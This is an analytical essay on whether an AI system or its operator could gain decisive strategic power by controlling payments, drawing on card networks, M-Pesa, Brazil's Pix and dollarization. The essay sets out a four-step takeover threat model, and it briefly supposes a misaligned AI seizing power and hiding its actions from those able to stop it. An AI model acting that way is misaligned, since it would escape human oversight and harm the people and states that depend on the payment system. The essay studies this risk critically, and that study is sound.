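# Could an AI system gain decisive power by becoming a dominant means of payment?

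## Money, payment, settlement and decisive power

Money is whatever people accept to settle a debt or pay for a purchase, and a payment network is the rules, software and contracts used to move payments between people. Whoever issues money or runs a payment network has some power over the people who depend on it. An AI system, or the company or government that runs one, might try to build on that power until nobody else could reverse its position. No AI system has done this, so the evidence comes from other forms of money and other networks. That evidence is hard to judge without a few terms from monetary economics and one from the study of AI risk.

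### What money does

Economists usually describe money by its uses. *Money in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), an introduction from the Bank of England, lists three. Money is a medium of exchange, which people accept because they plan to spend it. Even non-smokers accepted cigarettes for this reason in some prisoner-of-war camps. Money is also a unit of account, in which shops set their prices, and a store of value, which keeps its worth from one month to the next. Something can serve one of these uses without serving the others. A house stores value well, for example, but people don't normally pay for things with houses. In the five years after the First World War, German prices doubled 38 times, and some Germans began to buy and sell in foreign currencies.

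People may adopt a new means of payment for purchases but not for pricing or saving. For example, they could make a billion purchases a day with an AI company's token while shops still set prices in dollars and families still saved in them. The company would then have much less power over the economy than a central bank has.

Most modern money is a kind of IOU. A banknote is an IOU from the central bank, and a bank deposit is an IOU from a commercial bank to its customer. Commercial banks also hold reserves, which are IOUs from the central bank. McLeay and colleagues report that deposits made up 97 percent of the money the British public held at the end of 2013, so private companies already create most of the money in daily use.

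The key feature of money, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), is that people accept it as final settlement "with no questions asked". They rarely think about which bank owes them the money in their account. The BIS, which central banks own, attributes this to a two-tier system. Commercial banks deal with the public, while the central bank supplies the asset in which banks settle with each other and lends to solvent banks that run short of cash. A dollar at one bank therefore stays equal to a dollar at another, even when banks are under strain.

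Stablecoins are an attempt to do without part of this structure. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. BIS puts the total at about $320 billion in May 2026, compared with trillions of dollars in bank deposits, and finds that people use stablecoins mostly to trade other crypto-assets. Stablecoins redeemable in an official currency use that currency as their unit of account instead of creating a new one, and 99.4 percent of them by value use the dollar.

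### Issuing, instructing and settling

Creating money, carrying messages about it and moving it are separate activities. A paper from Brookings, a Washington research institute, illustrates this with SWIFT, the Belgian messaging network that links more than 11,000 financial institutions. SWIFT carries instructions about who should pay whom but does not move funds. The dollars move through systems such as Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, and CHIPS, a private system that settles about $1.8 trillion a day.

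The standard vocabulary comes from *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, published by the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks that sets rules for these systems. The glossary defines a payment instruction as an order to carry out a payment, clearing as the exchange and checking of those orders before money moves, and settlement as the discharge of the obligation. The law defines the moment when settlement becomes final, meaning that the transfer is irrevocable and unconditional.

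### A 50-dollar purchase

Suppose a customer in an American shop taps a credit card to buy a $50 pair of shoes. The terminal reads the card's type and issuing bank. Software in the terminal or at the shop's payment processor then chooses which network will carry the payment request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024), the shop can write its own routing instructions or let the customer choose. If it does neither, the terminal gives priority to one network. Debit cards typically leave some choice, while a credit card may run only on the network named on its front. The shop can also refuse the card at this point.

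The request goes next to the shop's own bank, called the acquiring bank. Shops do not join Mastercard directly. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), which draws on a briefing Mastercard gave to Federal Reserve analysts, explains that the company prefers a regulated bank to stand behind each merchant. If no acquiring bank will sponsor the shop, it cannot take the card, even if its customers want to use it.

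Mastercard forwards the request to the customer's bank, the issuing bank. The network sets the rules for participation, so it can in principle exclude a bank that breaks them. The issuing bank has the most direct power to block the payment. It checks that the account is open, that the customer has $50 of credit left and that nothing looks like fraud, then approves or declines. This takes seconds, and the customer leaves with the shoes before any money has moved between the banks.

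Clearing follows, usually within a day. The shop sends its approved sales to the acquiring bank in a batch, the bank passes them on, and Mastercard's computers work out what each bank must pay or receive in total. If the records arrive on time, the network's rules oblige the issuing bank to honour the sale. Settlement is then a single net transfer to or from each bank, which combines the $50 sale with thousands of others. The money passes through Mastercard's settlement account, mostly over Fedwire, and the Federal Reserve could stop it by cutting off a bank's access. If the issuing bank fails before it pays, Mastercard pays the acquiring bank.

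Clearing and settlement together take one to three business days, according to the Congressional Research Service, though the shop's bank often credits the shop sooner. The bank may also hold back some of the money if it expects disputes. After a 3 percent fee, the top of the usual range, the shop keeps $48.50 of the $50. The issuing bank takes the largest share of the $1.50 fee, and the network takes perhaps 7 cents.

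The customer can still contest the sale, for example if the shop charged the card twice. Herbst-Murphy describes how the network mediates between the two banks. If the customer wins, the network deducts the $50 from what it owes the acquiring bank and credits the issuing bank. This new transfer leaves the original settlement in place.

Governments can put pressure on every institution in this chain. Two former SWIFT executives quoted by Brookings note that the United States can forbid its banks to process dollar transactions for a foreign bank that ignores American sanctions. A cash payment involves no institution that could block it. A stablecoin payment involves fewer such institutions than a card payment, since the token can pass between digital wallets without a bank, but BIS points out that issuers keep control of outstanding balances and have often frozen them.

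So a card payment needs the approval of several parties, any of which can block it. An AI system that took over one link would gain a veto. Taking over several would give it more power, and American Express and Discover already combine several links, each acting as network, issuing bank and acquiring bank.

### Decisive strategic advantage

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014 and that Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes. Military superiority is the obvious way to get one, but writers on AI have also considered economic ways. Forethought asks whether the leading AI country could outgrow all the others, and RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) looks for the conditions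 under which an early lead in AI reinforces itself instead of fading.

Control of payments would be a narrower route than either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the nearest general description of it, warning that leading countries or companies could make a temporary advantage permanent by seizing sources of power before others see their importance. Its examples include rare earth minerals and sites for power generation. A payment network might be another example if its political value became clear only after everybody depended on it. This is conjecture and rests on many assumptions.

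Decisive power is a demanding standard. EA Forum's reference page *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage is relative to an actor's circumstances. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. The page also notes that domination may demand much more than the power to destroy, and may require a position that no existing or future attack could overturn. An operator that could switch off a country's payments for a week could do terrible damage, but the government might still seize the operator's offices and servers the week after.

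An arrangement should therefore count as irreversible only if others want to undo it, make a serious attempt to do so, and fail. Many arrangements survive only because nobody has tried hard to end them, so their age is weak evidence that they are irreversible. The Bank of Amsterdam, founded in 1609, made the Dutch guilder what the BIS calls the first truly global reserve currency, and it functioned well for over a century. An observer in 1750 could reasonably have thought its position permanent. But heavy lending to an affiliated body, with no state revenue behind the bank, brought it down in the 1780s. Nobody can observe irreversibility directly, but one can watch attempts fail and ask whether the challengers had stronger measures that they chose not to use.

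World domination is also too coarse a measure for most of the evidence, which concerns single countries and companies. A much weaker standard than Bostrom's is lasting dominance over one country or sector. An issuer or operator meets it if people there cannot do without its money or network for years, if it can impose terms they would otherwise refuse, and if serious efforts by rivals or the local government have failed to weaken its position. It can meet this standard even if a stronger outside power might be able to end the arrangement.

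### Who would hold the power, and from where

An "AI takeover of payments" could be the work of a company, government or small group that uses AI for its own purposes, or of an AI acting on its own to pursue goals its operator did not give it. Arguments about one case often do not apply to the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes the two when it discusses a country that races to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The country may intend to hold the power itself, but a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, may seize it instead. The paper gives this as a reason to think the strategy is fundamentally flawed.

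The difference matters for payments because a company has a legal name, licences and bank accounts, which help it do business but also give a court something to seize. An AI acting on its own would need people or companies to hold those things for it, or a form of money that doesn't require them. The two cases can also overlap, for example when an operator loses control of the AI that manages its network.

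Either actor could occupy one of three positions. An issuer creates money and owes its holders whatever it has promised them. The "issuing bank" in a card purchase is named for issuing the card, but it is also an issuer in this sense because it creates deposits. A network operator can decide whose money circulates even if it creates none itself. The Suffolk Bank of Boston, for example, cleared the notes of private banks across New England from 1825 to 1858 and, according to the BIS, stamped the notes of failed banks in red ink to stop them from circulating.

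The remaining position belongs to whoever controls the software that chooses how a user pays. In the shoe shop, that software was in the terminal. The Congressional Research Service finds that when a merchant sets no routing instructions, the payment will probably pass through a network affiliated with Visa. Such defaults direct a great deal of money without anyone at the counter making a choice. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks such as shopping with little step-by-step direction, could likewise choose how the buyer pays.

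### The argument in four steps

The case that a means of payment could bring an AI system or its operator decisive power runs as follows:

1. People and businesses adopt the new means of payment very widely.
2. Wide use gives whoever runs it a large income, from fees or from seigniorage (what an issuer earns because people hold its money), or gives it control over who can pay whom.
3. The income or control turns into power over people and states, so that they act against their own wishes in matters well beyond payments.
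4. That power survives when users, rivals and governments resist it.

All four must hold. Visa shows how far an operator can get with the first two. Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports 257.5 billion transactions on its networks in the year to September 2025, payments of $14.2 trillion and net income of about $20 billion. But Visa is still subject to the law. In 2010 Congress capped debit card fees and imposed routing rules to make the networks compete, and Visa had to comply with both.

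The argument also requires the dominant means of payment to come before the power. If a group took a country by force and then made everyone use its currency, it would have lasting power and a dominant means of payment, but this would not be evidence for the argument because the currency's dominance would result from the power.

The chance that every step happens is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. For illustration, if each of four steps had a 50 percent chance given the steps before it, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. The conditional chances matter because the steps probably share causes. An AI capable enough to win the world's payments from Visa and the banks would probably also be unusually good at lobbying, finding gaps in the law and anticipating its opponents, so success at adoption would be some evidence about the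 later steps. That evidence would be of a different kind for an operator using the AI for its own plans than for an AI acting alone, which may have to hide what it is doing from the people best placed to stop it.

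## How payment networks win users and keep them

A payment account is of little use until other people accept payment through it. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Doubling the number of users from ten to twenty raises the number of possible pairs of payer and payee from 90 to 380, though most of those pairs will never do business. Shoppers want a card that most shops take, and shops want to take the cards that most shoppers carry, so each side has a reason to wait for the other.

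Network effects make a payment network hard to start and, once it is large, hard to leave. An AI company that wanted decisive power through payments would have to draw people away from cards, bank transfers and cash, and then keep them when a rival or a government offered an alternative.

### The critical share

In a simple model, everyone uses one of two networks, an established one and a newcomer. Each user gains *b* multiplied by the share of other people on the same network. The newcomer's users gain an extra *q*, perhaps because it is cheaper or faster. A user who switches in either direction loses *s*, which represents the trouble of opening an account, learning a new app and telling regular payers about the change. If the newcomer's share is *x*, its users each get *bx* + *q*, while users of the established network each get *b*(1 − *x*).

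A user of the established network will switch to the newcomer if *bx* + *q* − *s* is greater than *b*(1 − *x*), meaning the newcomer's share, *x*, is above (*b* − *q* + *s*)/(2*b*). A user of the newcomer will switch back if *b*(1 − *x*) − *s* is greater than *bx* + *q*, meaning *x* is below (*b* − *q* − *s*)/(2*b*). With *b* = 1, *q* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.3, people join the newcomer when its share is above 55 percent and leave when it is below 25 percent.

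| Newcomer's share | Established user stays | Established user joins newcomer | Newcomer's user stays | Newcomer's user goes back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Newcomer loses users |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Nobody moves |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Newcomer gains users |

The gap between 25 and 55 percent is lock-in, a state in which users stay with a network they would leave if all could move together. When the newcomer has 40 percent of users, a user of the established network gets 0.6. After the switching cost, moving alone would bring only 0.3, but moving with everybody else would bring 0.9. The gap is *s*/*b* wide, so it shrinks as switching becomes easier. Even with no switching cost, the newcomer would need 40 percent of users before anyone else wanted to join, despite being the better network.

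A newcomer could get that far by paying people to join. In the example, the first user would need a payment of 1.1, and each later user would need less, until at 55 percent people would join without being paid. If each recruit accepted just enough money to make joining worthwhile and agreed to stay, the newcomer would spend an average of 0.55 on each. A rich company could afford this if the sums were small enough in real money, but the established network could respond with payments of its own.

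*Co-ordination and Lock-in*, Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the economics of switching costs and network effects, describes how firms offer low prices and introductory deals early on because they expect to profit from their power over customers later. This "competition for the market" can be fiercer than competition between compatible products, so the early deals may make up for some of what customers later lose to lock-in. The economist Spulber is sceptical of the usual account of technology lock-in, which relies on externalities, meaning inefficient interactions outside any market transaction. A payment network usually has an owner who can set prices, and an owner who profits when the network grows has a reason to pay for that growth.

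The model also understates newcomers' chances because it treats all other users as equally useful. Most people pay the same few relatives and shops again and again, so a network with 2 percent of a country's population might include nearly everyone a particular family pays. People may also join a newcomer that has only 5 percent of users if they believe it will soon have 60 percent, and a famous company could more easily create that belief.

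### Using two networks at once

So far we have assumed that each user has only one account. Many people have several, which economists call multi-homing, and this greatly changes the result.

Someone who opens an account with the newcomer and keeps the old one can still pay everybody on the established network. The switching cost, *s*, falls to the trouble of opening a second account. If that trouble is negligible, *s* is zero and the joining and leaving thresholds meet at 40 percent. The 40 percent barrier then disappears too, because joining doesn't cut the user off from anyone. Suppose everyone keeps the old account and the newcomer's advantage of 0.2 applies only to payments made through it. If the switching cost is 0.01, a second account is worth opening once 5 percent of other people have joined the newcomer.

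Linking the networks has a similar effect. If users of either network can pay users of the other, everyone gets the full *b* whichever network they use. An established user then joins the newcomer if *q* is greater than *s*. The newcomer's share no longer matters, so there is no critical share and no gap. But switching costs can still keep existing users from moving. With *q* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.3, existing users would stay, while people choosing a network for the first time would pick the newcomer.

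Lock-in therefore depends on keeping networks separate and making a second account inconvenient. A dominant operator would want to do both, though a regulator could forbid these practices. An AI agent that held accounts on several networks and compared them at every purchase would also weaken lock-in, at least if its own operator let it choose freely.

### How M-Pesa got started

Kenya is one of the clearest cases of a private company winning most of a country's electronic payments. Safaricom, the country's largest mobile phone company, launched M-Pesa, a mobile money service, in March 2007. A customer gives cash to an agent, often a small shop, and gets a balance of the same amount on their phone. The customer can send the balance to another phone by text message, and the recipient can exchange it for cash at any agent. Safaricom is therefore both an issuer, because it owes customers their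 balances, and the operator of the network.

*Mobile Money* (Jack and Suri, 2011) describes how people were already using their phones to send money before Safaricom offered a service for it. They sent each other prepaid airtime, which the recipient could sell to a local broker for cash. Safaricom turned this practice into a product after a donor-funded pilot.

M-Pesa could be useful before half of Kenya used it. Its main competition was informal: people carried money home themselves or sent it with friends and bus drivers. These methods were slow, and thieves took some of the money. *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (Jack and Suri, 2014) found that the transfers in its sample travelled 200 kilometres on average, about a $5 bus ride. M-Pesa deposits were free, sending money cost about 40 cents, and withdrawing it cost 1 to 2 percent, so moving $40 cost roughly $0.80 to $1.20.

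Even the first M-Pesa users could send money to any mobile phone in Kenya, including phones on competing networks. Recipients did not have to be registered, though withdrawals cost more for those who weren't. Safaricom also began with a large customer base of its own, and had nearly 80 percent of the country's mobile phone market at the time of the 2011 paper.

Customers still needed somewhere nearby to deposit and withdraw cash, but shopkeepers had little reason to act as agents, keeping cash and M-Pesa balances on hand, until enough customers came. Safaricom paid agents a commission on each deposit and withdrawal. In the first year customers joined faster than agents, and the number of users per agent rose from 200 to 1,000. Agents then joined faster than customers, and the ratio fell to about 600 by mid-2009. By April 2011 Kenya had about 28,000 M-Pesa agents, while the whole banking industry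 had 1,063 branches in 2010.

M-Pesa spread very fast. New registrations passed 5,000 a day in August 2007 and approached 10,000 a day that December. About 70 percent of Kenyan adults had access to the service within four years of its launch.

The service also helped Safaricom's phone business. M-Pesa brought in only 11 percent of the company's revenue in 2010, but GSMA Intelligence's *Mobile money helps Safaricom strengthen lead in Kenya* (2010) presents it as a good example of how to keep prepaid phone customers, who can otherwise leave easily. Mbiti and Weil calculate in *Mobile Banking* (2011) that M-Pesa also caused competitors such as Western Union to lower their prices.

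### What M-Pesa did for households

Jack and Suri followed the same Kenyan households for years, so their surveys show who adopted M-Pesa and how it benefited them. In September 2008 they interviewed 3,000 randomly chosen households in an area that held 92 percent of the population, leaving out the remote north and east, where M-Pesa had few agents. They oversampled places with many agents and reweighted the results to correct for this. In 2009 they found 2,016 of the households again.

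M-Pesa use rose from 43 percent of those households to nearly 70 percent in about a year. Richer families adopted it first, but poorer ones followed quickly. Among the quarter of households that spent least, use rose from 19 to 40 percent. Only 4 percent of households stopped using M-Pesa between the two surveys. One would expect this from a network that had passed its critical share, but also from a service that people simply liked.

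In the 2014 paper, Jack and Suri tested whether M-Pesa helped families through bad times, such as an illness or a lost income. They compared how the same household's consumption responded to such shocks before and after it began to use M-Pesa, and compared this change with that in households that did not use it. After a shock, consumption fell by 7 percent among non-users but did not fall measurably among users. This was partly because users were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive money from relatives and friends, and received it from more people.

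Families that adopt a new service may differ from other families in ways that also protect them from hardship. The researchers therefore measured access by the spread of M-Pesa agents, whose number had grown fourfold between surveys. They also found in older data that families in places that later gained many agents had coped no better with shocks before M-Pesa existed. This makes a causal effect fairly convincing, although the agents were not placed at random.

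Suri and Jack, in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, extended the work to five survey rounds between 2008 and 2014. They compared the 2014 circumstances of households that had gained many nearby agents from 2008 to 2010 with those of households that had gained few. By their estimate, mobile money lifted 194,000 households out of extreme poverty, about 2 percent of all Kenyan households, and led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main work. Families headed by women gained most. Among these families, gaining six agents within a kilometre, rather than none, was associated with 18.5 percent higher consumption.

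These long-run numbers are less certain than the results on shocks. Outside Nairobi, 35 percent of the households had dropped out of the survey by 2014, and the researchers stopped surveying Nairobi after 2011. The 194,000 figure also comes from applying estimates from about 1,600 households to the whole country. Still, the studies give good reason to think that people adopted M-Pesa because it helped them, and that losing access would have hurt them. Without M-Pesa, a poor family that relied on it in an emergency might have had to cut its spending by several percent.

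The evidence that M-Pesa became a means of payment is stronger than the evidence that people kept their wealth in it. Most users told Jack and Suri that they used it to save, but Mbiti and Weil found little evidence that people stored wealth there. Perhaps users kept small sums for short periods and called this saving. M-Pesa also did not replace Kenya's unit of account, since its balances have always been in Kenyan shillings.

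### M-Pesa's position in 2026

M-Pesa is still dominant after 19 years. Business Daily's *Airtel Money bets on low fees against M-Pesa as market matures* gives it 88.8 percent of Kenya's 54 million mobile money subscriptions in June 2026. Wakoba (2026), in *Safaricom Dismissed 118 Employees in Fraud Cases*, reports that it handled 46.4 billion transactions worth 41.7 trillion shillings in the year to March 2026. That is about 127 million transactions a day, up from 107,000 a day in the year to September 2008.

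But M-Pesa's lead has been shrinking slowly. Amadala (2025) puts its share at roughly 95 percent in 2023 and 89.7 percent in September 2025, and attributes Airtel Money's gains to lower fees and more agents. Airtel Money has 11.1 percent. Less than five years earlier, it had just over 3 percent, according to Telecompaper's *Airtel Money Kenya plans new merchant tools to continue market share expansion*. Airtel Money's parent company has signalled a price war.

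With these numbers, the model predicts that Airtel Money would lose users at a market share of either 3 percent or 11 percent if each Kenyan could use only one network. Airtel Money is growing, probably because people can use more than one network at once (multi-homing). The Communications Authority of Kenya's *Third Quarter Sector Statistics Report for the Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026) counts 53.4 million active mobile money subscriptions in a population of 53.3 million. Since the population includes small children, many adults must have more than one subscription. They can try Airtel Money for its low fees without leaving M-Pesa.

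Multi-homing also makes the shares harder to interpret. A person who opens an Airtel Money account but makes nine in ten payments through M-Pesa counts as one subscription for each company, so M-Pesa's share of payments could be higher than its share of mobile money subscriptions. In its phone business, Safaricom has gained share, from 66.8 percent of mobile subscriptions in December 2025 to 69.8 percent in June 2026, according to Business Daily's *Safaricom widens mobile market lead over Airtel*.

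Banks are competing for payments too. Kajilwa reports in *Why banks are slowly winning the turf war against mobile money* that mobile money transactions fell by 30 percent in 2025 as Kenyans turned away from services that depend on agents. This is hard to reconcile with Safaricom's own totals unless the two use different measures. The fall may have been in cash deposits and withdrawals at agents, while payments directly from phones kept growing.

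### What power Safaricom gained

Safaricom has a lot of power over its users. Most Kenyan households have relied on its M-Pesa payment service for more than a decade, and a competitor with lower fees has taken only a small part of the market. An outage or deliberate cut-off would disrupt much of the economy. It is much less clear that Safaricom has power over the Kenyan state.

The early rules are mixed evidence of Safaricom's influence over the central bank. The bank limited each M-Pesa transaction to 35,000 shillings, about $470, and each balance to 50,000 shillings, and it doubled the limits only in 2011. Jack and Suri describe a company that was wary of the central bank and "at pains to stress" that M-Pesa was not a bank. But the rules on how Safaricom kept its customers' money were lenient. The company put the cash in ordinary accounts at commercial banks, had unrestricted access to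 it, and could withdraw large amounts without notice. Safaricom's influence might explain this leniency, but so might the central bank's hope that M-Pesa would reach people the banks had not served.

In 2026 Kenya's Treasury and central bank proposed a larger change, a bill that would repeal the payments law in force since 2014 (Polity, *Kenya National Payment System Bill, 2026 proposes comprehensive overhaul*, 2026). Public comments were due by 9 October. The bill would let the central bank require banks and payment providers to share customer data with licensed third parties (Abuya, *Kenya’s new payments bill could force banks to share customer data*, 2026). M-Pesa is one of the bill's main targets, according to Techweez's *New Payment Bill Wants to Force Banks and M-PESA to Open Up* (2026).

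Sharing data would mostly make it easier to switch providers, since a new provider could use a customer's payment history to offer a loan or an account. Linking networks, which regulators call interoperability, would go further because a network's size would matter less. In allAfrica's *Kenya* (2 December 2026), the operator of Pesalink, a Kenyan system for instant payments between banks, calls for a move from closed payment systems to open ones that let customers pay across institutions. Its chief executive, Gituku Kirika, says Kenya has made significant progress on shared infrastructure but wants the system opened up further.

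Safaricom meets part of the standard for lasting dominance over a country or sector. People have depended on its network for years, and its main rival has weakened it only a little. But there is no sign that it has made the government act against its own wishes in matters beyond payments. Such influence could be hard to see, because a regulator may avoid a fight it expects to be hard. The case that Safaricom has political power would be stronger if the government pushed hard for the bill and Safaricom defeated it or got its main provisions removed.

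### How Pix overtook the private networks

Brazil's central bank created and runs Pix, an instant payment system that launched fully on 16 November 2020. Pix moves deposits that people already have at banks and other institutions, and does not issue any money itself. Customers use it through those institutions' apps. To receive money, a person can register a "key" such as a tax number, which the payer enters instead of full bank details, or show the payer a QR code.

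Brazil already had electronic payments, but large banks and card networks controlled the systems, charged high fees and limited when people could make transfers, according to Payment Expert (2026), a trade publication. Ilan Goldfajn, then the central bank's president, proposed a cheap, nearly instant system, which became Pix. Within months of its launch, Pix overtook bank transfers, payment slips and cheques combined, Financial IT reports.

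The growth continued. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026), the central bank's own report on the system, has these totals:

| Year | Pix transactions (billions) | Value (trillions of reais) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| 2022 | 24.0 | 10.9 |
| 2023 | 41.7 | 17.1 |
| 2024 | 63.4 | 26.4 |
| 2025 | 79.8 | 35.3 |

In December 2025, 148 million people, or about 86 percent of Brazilian adults, made or received a Pix payment, according to a presentation by the central bank's president, Galípolo (2026). Monthly volume reached a record 8 billion transactions in June 2026 (Matera, *Pix by the Numbers*, 2026).

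People first used Pix mainly to pay each other. In 2020, 85 percent of transactions were between individuals and 6 percent were from individuals to businesses. By 2025 the shares were 44 and 43 percent. Starting with payments between individuals probably helped Pix get past the problem of shops and shoppers each waiting for the other to adopt it. Once most customers had used Pix with friends and family, a shop that accepted it could expect many of them to pay that way. Most Pix payments are small, and half of those to businesses are for about 25 reais or less.

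Users had little reason not to try Pix, since they kept their existing bank account and cards and it was a new function in an app they already had. From the start, they could also pay customers of many other institutions. PYMNTS's *Pix Turns 5 as Brazil’s Real-Time Payments Shift Accelerates* attributes the strong network effects to the authorities, who required open participation and supplied the technical framework. In the model, a government that puts 80 percent of bank accounts on a new network takes it past the 55 percent threshold before any user makes a choice. People then had reason to use Pix because it was fast, low-cost and available at any hour. The pandemic may also have helped, since it had made people keener to pay without cash.

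The central bank also has powers that a private newcomer lacks. It decides which institutions can take part in Pix and what they must offer. In October 2024, for example, it made them all offer scheduled recurring payments, which had been optional. It can fine a large institution up to 200,000 reais a day for failing to comply with its orders, and an institution expelled as a penalty must wait five years before reapplying. A private company would have to persuade or pay banks to join and to offer such features.

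### How permanent private networks are

Brazil's experience is good evidence that network effects don't make private payment networks permanent. In the second half of 2025, Pix carried 54.7 percent of the country's payment transactions, against 30.4 percent for cards, according to central bank data reported by Monitor do Mercado. Pix took about five years to overtake networks that had had decades to build up their users. Officials and analysts cited in bne IntelliNews' *Brazil’s Pix challenges US payment dominance* (2026) also credit it with reducing Brazil's dependence on foreign payment networks, an aim that Russia has pursued with its Mir cards.

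But the private networks have survived. Brazilians made 23.8 billion card payments in those six months. Credit card transactions rose 9.4 percent from a year before, while debit card use was flat. Credit cards let people buy now and pay later, which a basic Pix payment does not, although some banks now offer loans with Pix. So Pix, a public network, took most of the growth in payments, while the older networks kept the uses in which they had an advantage.

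The economist Nouriel Roubini, in *Money Will Not Be Revolutionized*, argues that network effects favour existing systems and that money will remain under state control because it matters too much for national security. Brazil's Pix fits his second claim better than his first. Existing systems had the advantage there, but the central bank overcame it because it could bring the banks onto a new network. A private newcomer without that authority would probably have found it much harder. Private companies can still win users quickly where existing services are poor, as M-Pesa did in Kenya and Alipay and WeChat Pay did in China.

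An AI company that came to dominate payments would therefore have to worry about its own government building a public network like Pix. The government could do this most easily if people still kept their money in banks it supervised, because the new network could then reach nearly everyone at once. It would be harder if people held their money as balances issued by the company. A public network could not move those balances without the company's cooperation, and users would have to withdraw their money before using it elsewhere. Countries with weaker central banks, or with many people without bank accounts, would also find Brazil's approach difficult to copy.

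Even in Brazil, private companies have some control over how people reach Pix. The central bank allows customers to pay by holding a phone near a shop's terminal, but this works only on Android phones. The central bank says these payments have not yet shown a clear upward trend, partly because of this restriction and low public awareness. Another feature lets people start a Pix payment from a digital wallet separate from their bank's app. Its use rose from 7.4 million payments in 2024 to 64.5 million in 2025, which the central bank attributes to one established company adding the feature to its wallet.

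## How one currency displaces another

M-Pesa and Pix changed how people paid but not the currency they used. A user can easily try a new payment app for a month and go back if they dislike it.

A new currency is riskier to hold for people whose expenses are in the old one. Suppose a worker earns 1,000 pesos a month, owes 400 in rent, and puts the whole salary into a token issued by an AI company. If the token falls by 20 percent against the peso before rent day, the worker has 400 pesos' worth left after paying the landlord, instead of 600. If the worker's wages, rent and taxes were all in the token, the peso would be the risky choice. The safest currency for each person is therefore usually the one other people use in their contracts. This is a network effect, but holding a second currency doesn't remove it the way opening a second app does, because the worker still owes the rent in pesos.

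### Savings, contracts and prices

When a foreign currency replaces a country's own, economists call it dollarization. It can be official, when the law makes the foreign currency legal tender, or unofficial, when people just start using it. In the BIS study *Dollarisation and monetary control*, Hofmann, Mehrotra and Paulick (2026) also distinguish financial dollarization, in which people save and borrow in the foreign currency, from real dollarization, in which they pay and set prices in it.

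People usually switch their savings to a new currency before their everyday spending. A family that fears inflation can buy dollars with whatever pesos it has left at the end of the month, and needs only someone willing to sell them. It also gains more by switching savings than spending money, because it holds savings for longer. If prices rise by 5 percent a month, pesos kept for a year lose about 44 percent of their purchasing power, while pesos spent within a week lose about 1 percent.

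Large contracts tend to switch currencies next. The buyer and seller of a house only need to agree with each other, and the sum is large enough to justify some trouble. Argentines have long priced homes in dollars while supermarkets priced food in pesos. Everyday prices switch last because a grocer who wants to change currencies needs customers with dollars, suppliers who quote in dollars, and small change. Some shops work out their prices in dollars but accept pesos at that day's exchange rate.

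A government can change all three at once by law, and extreme inflation can shorten the sequence to a few months. But even if a company's token became a popular way to save, shops would normally still be far from setting their prices in it.

### Why a foreign currency stays

People often keep using a foreign currency after the inflation that drove them to it has ended. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that a temporary cause has a lasting effect. *Hysteresis in a simple model of currency substitution* (Uribe, 1997) explains it with network effects.

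In Uribe's model, households can buy each good with pesos or dollars. Pesos lose value through inflation. Dollars keep their value, but paying with them has an extra cost, perhaps because the shop has no change or doesn't know the exchange rate. This cost is higher for some goods than others, and it falls for everybody as the country gains experience with dollars. A household uses dollars for a good whenever the extra cost is lower than the loss from holding pesos.

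The share of goods that people buy with dollars, *s*, rises with inflation and with the country's experience of using dollars, *k*. Experience next year is (1 − *d*)*k* + *F*(*s*), where *d* is the rate at which people forget and *F*(*s*) is how much they learn by using dollars.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, people hold cash for a month before spending it, and monthly inflation is *p* percent. Paying in dollars costs an extra 4 percent for the easiest goods and 6 percent for the hardest, and experience, *k*, reduces this by 4*k* percentage points. The share of goods bought with dollars is then *s* = (*p* − 4 + 4*k*)/2. People always buy at least a fifth of goods with pesos, so *s* stays between 0 and 0.8. Each year *k* moves halfway towards *s*.

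This country dollarizes regardless of its history if inflation is above 4 percent a month. If inflation is below 2.4 percent, people eventually go back to using pesos for every purchase. Between those rates, the result depends on how much experience the country has with dollars. At 3 percent, the dollar stays in use if *k* is above 0.5 and falls out of use if it is below. The table follows two countries that start with 3 percent inflation and no experience with dollars, then have a crisis in which inflation doubles.

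| Year | Inflation, short crisis | Share bought with dollars | Inflation, long crisis | Share bought with dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% a month | 80% | 6% a month | 80% |
| 2 | 3% | 30% | 6% | 80% |
| 3 | 3% | 20% | 3% | 70% |
| 4 | 3% | 5% | 3% | 80% |
| 5 | 3% | 0% | 3% | 80% |

By year 5 the two countries have the same inflation but different currencies. To bring the peso back, the second government would have to push inflation below 2.4 percent a month and hold it there until people lost the habit of using dollars. With inflation at 1 percent a month, this would take a year, after which inflation could return to 3 percent a month and people would still keep leaving the dollar. Uribe points out that the peso does not have to keep its value as well as the dollar does, because paying in dollars always has some extra cost.

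Both currencies circulate in the dollarized state, which fits the experience of many countries with long periods of high inflation. If people never forgot, high inflation would eventually drive the national currency out completely.

### How long dollarization lasts

Bank deposits provide the best-documented evidence that foreign currency use persists after high inflation ends. Hofmann and colleagues studied the share of deposits in foreign currency in more than 130 economies from 1990 to 2019. In countries leaving a period when inflation had averaged above 100 percent a year over five years, the median share had climbed to around 50 percent, and it was about the same four years later. When they lowered the inflation threshold to 5 percent, the median share was below 30 percent, but again it did not fall much afterwards.

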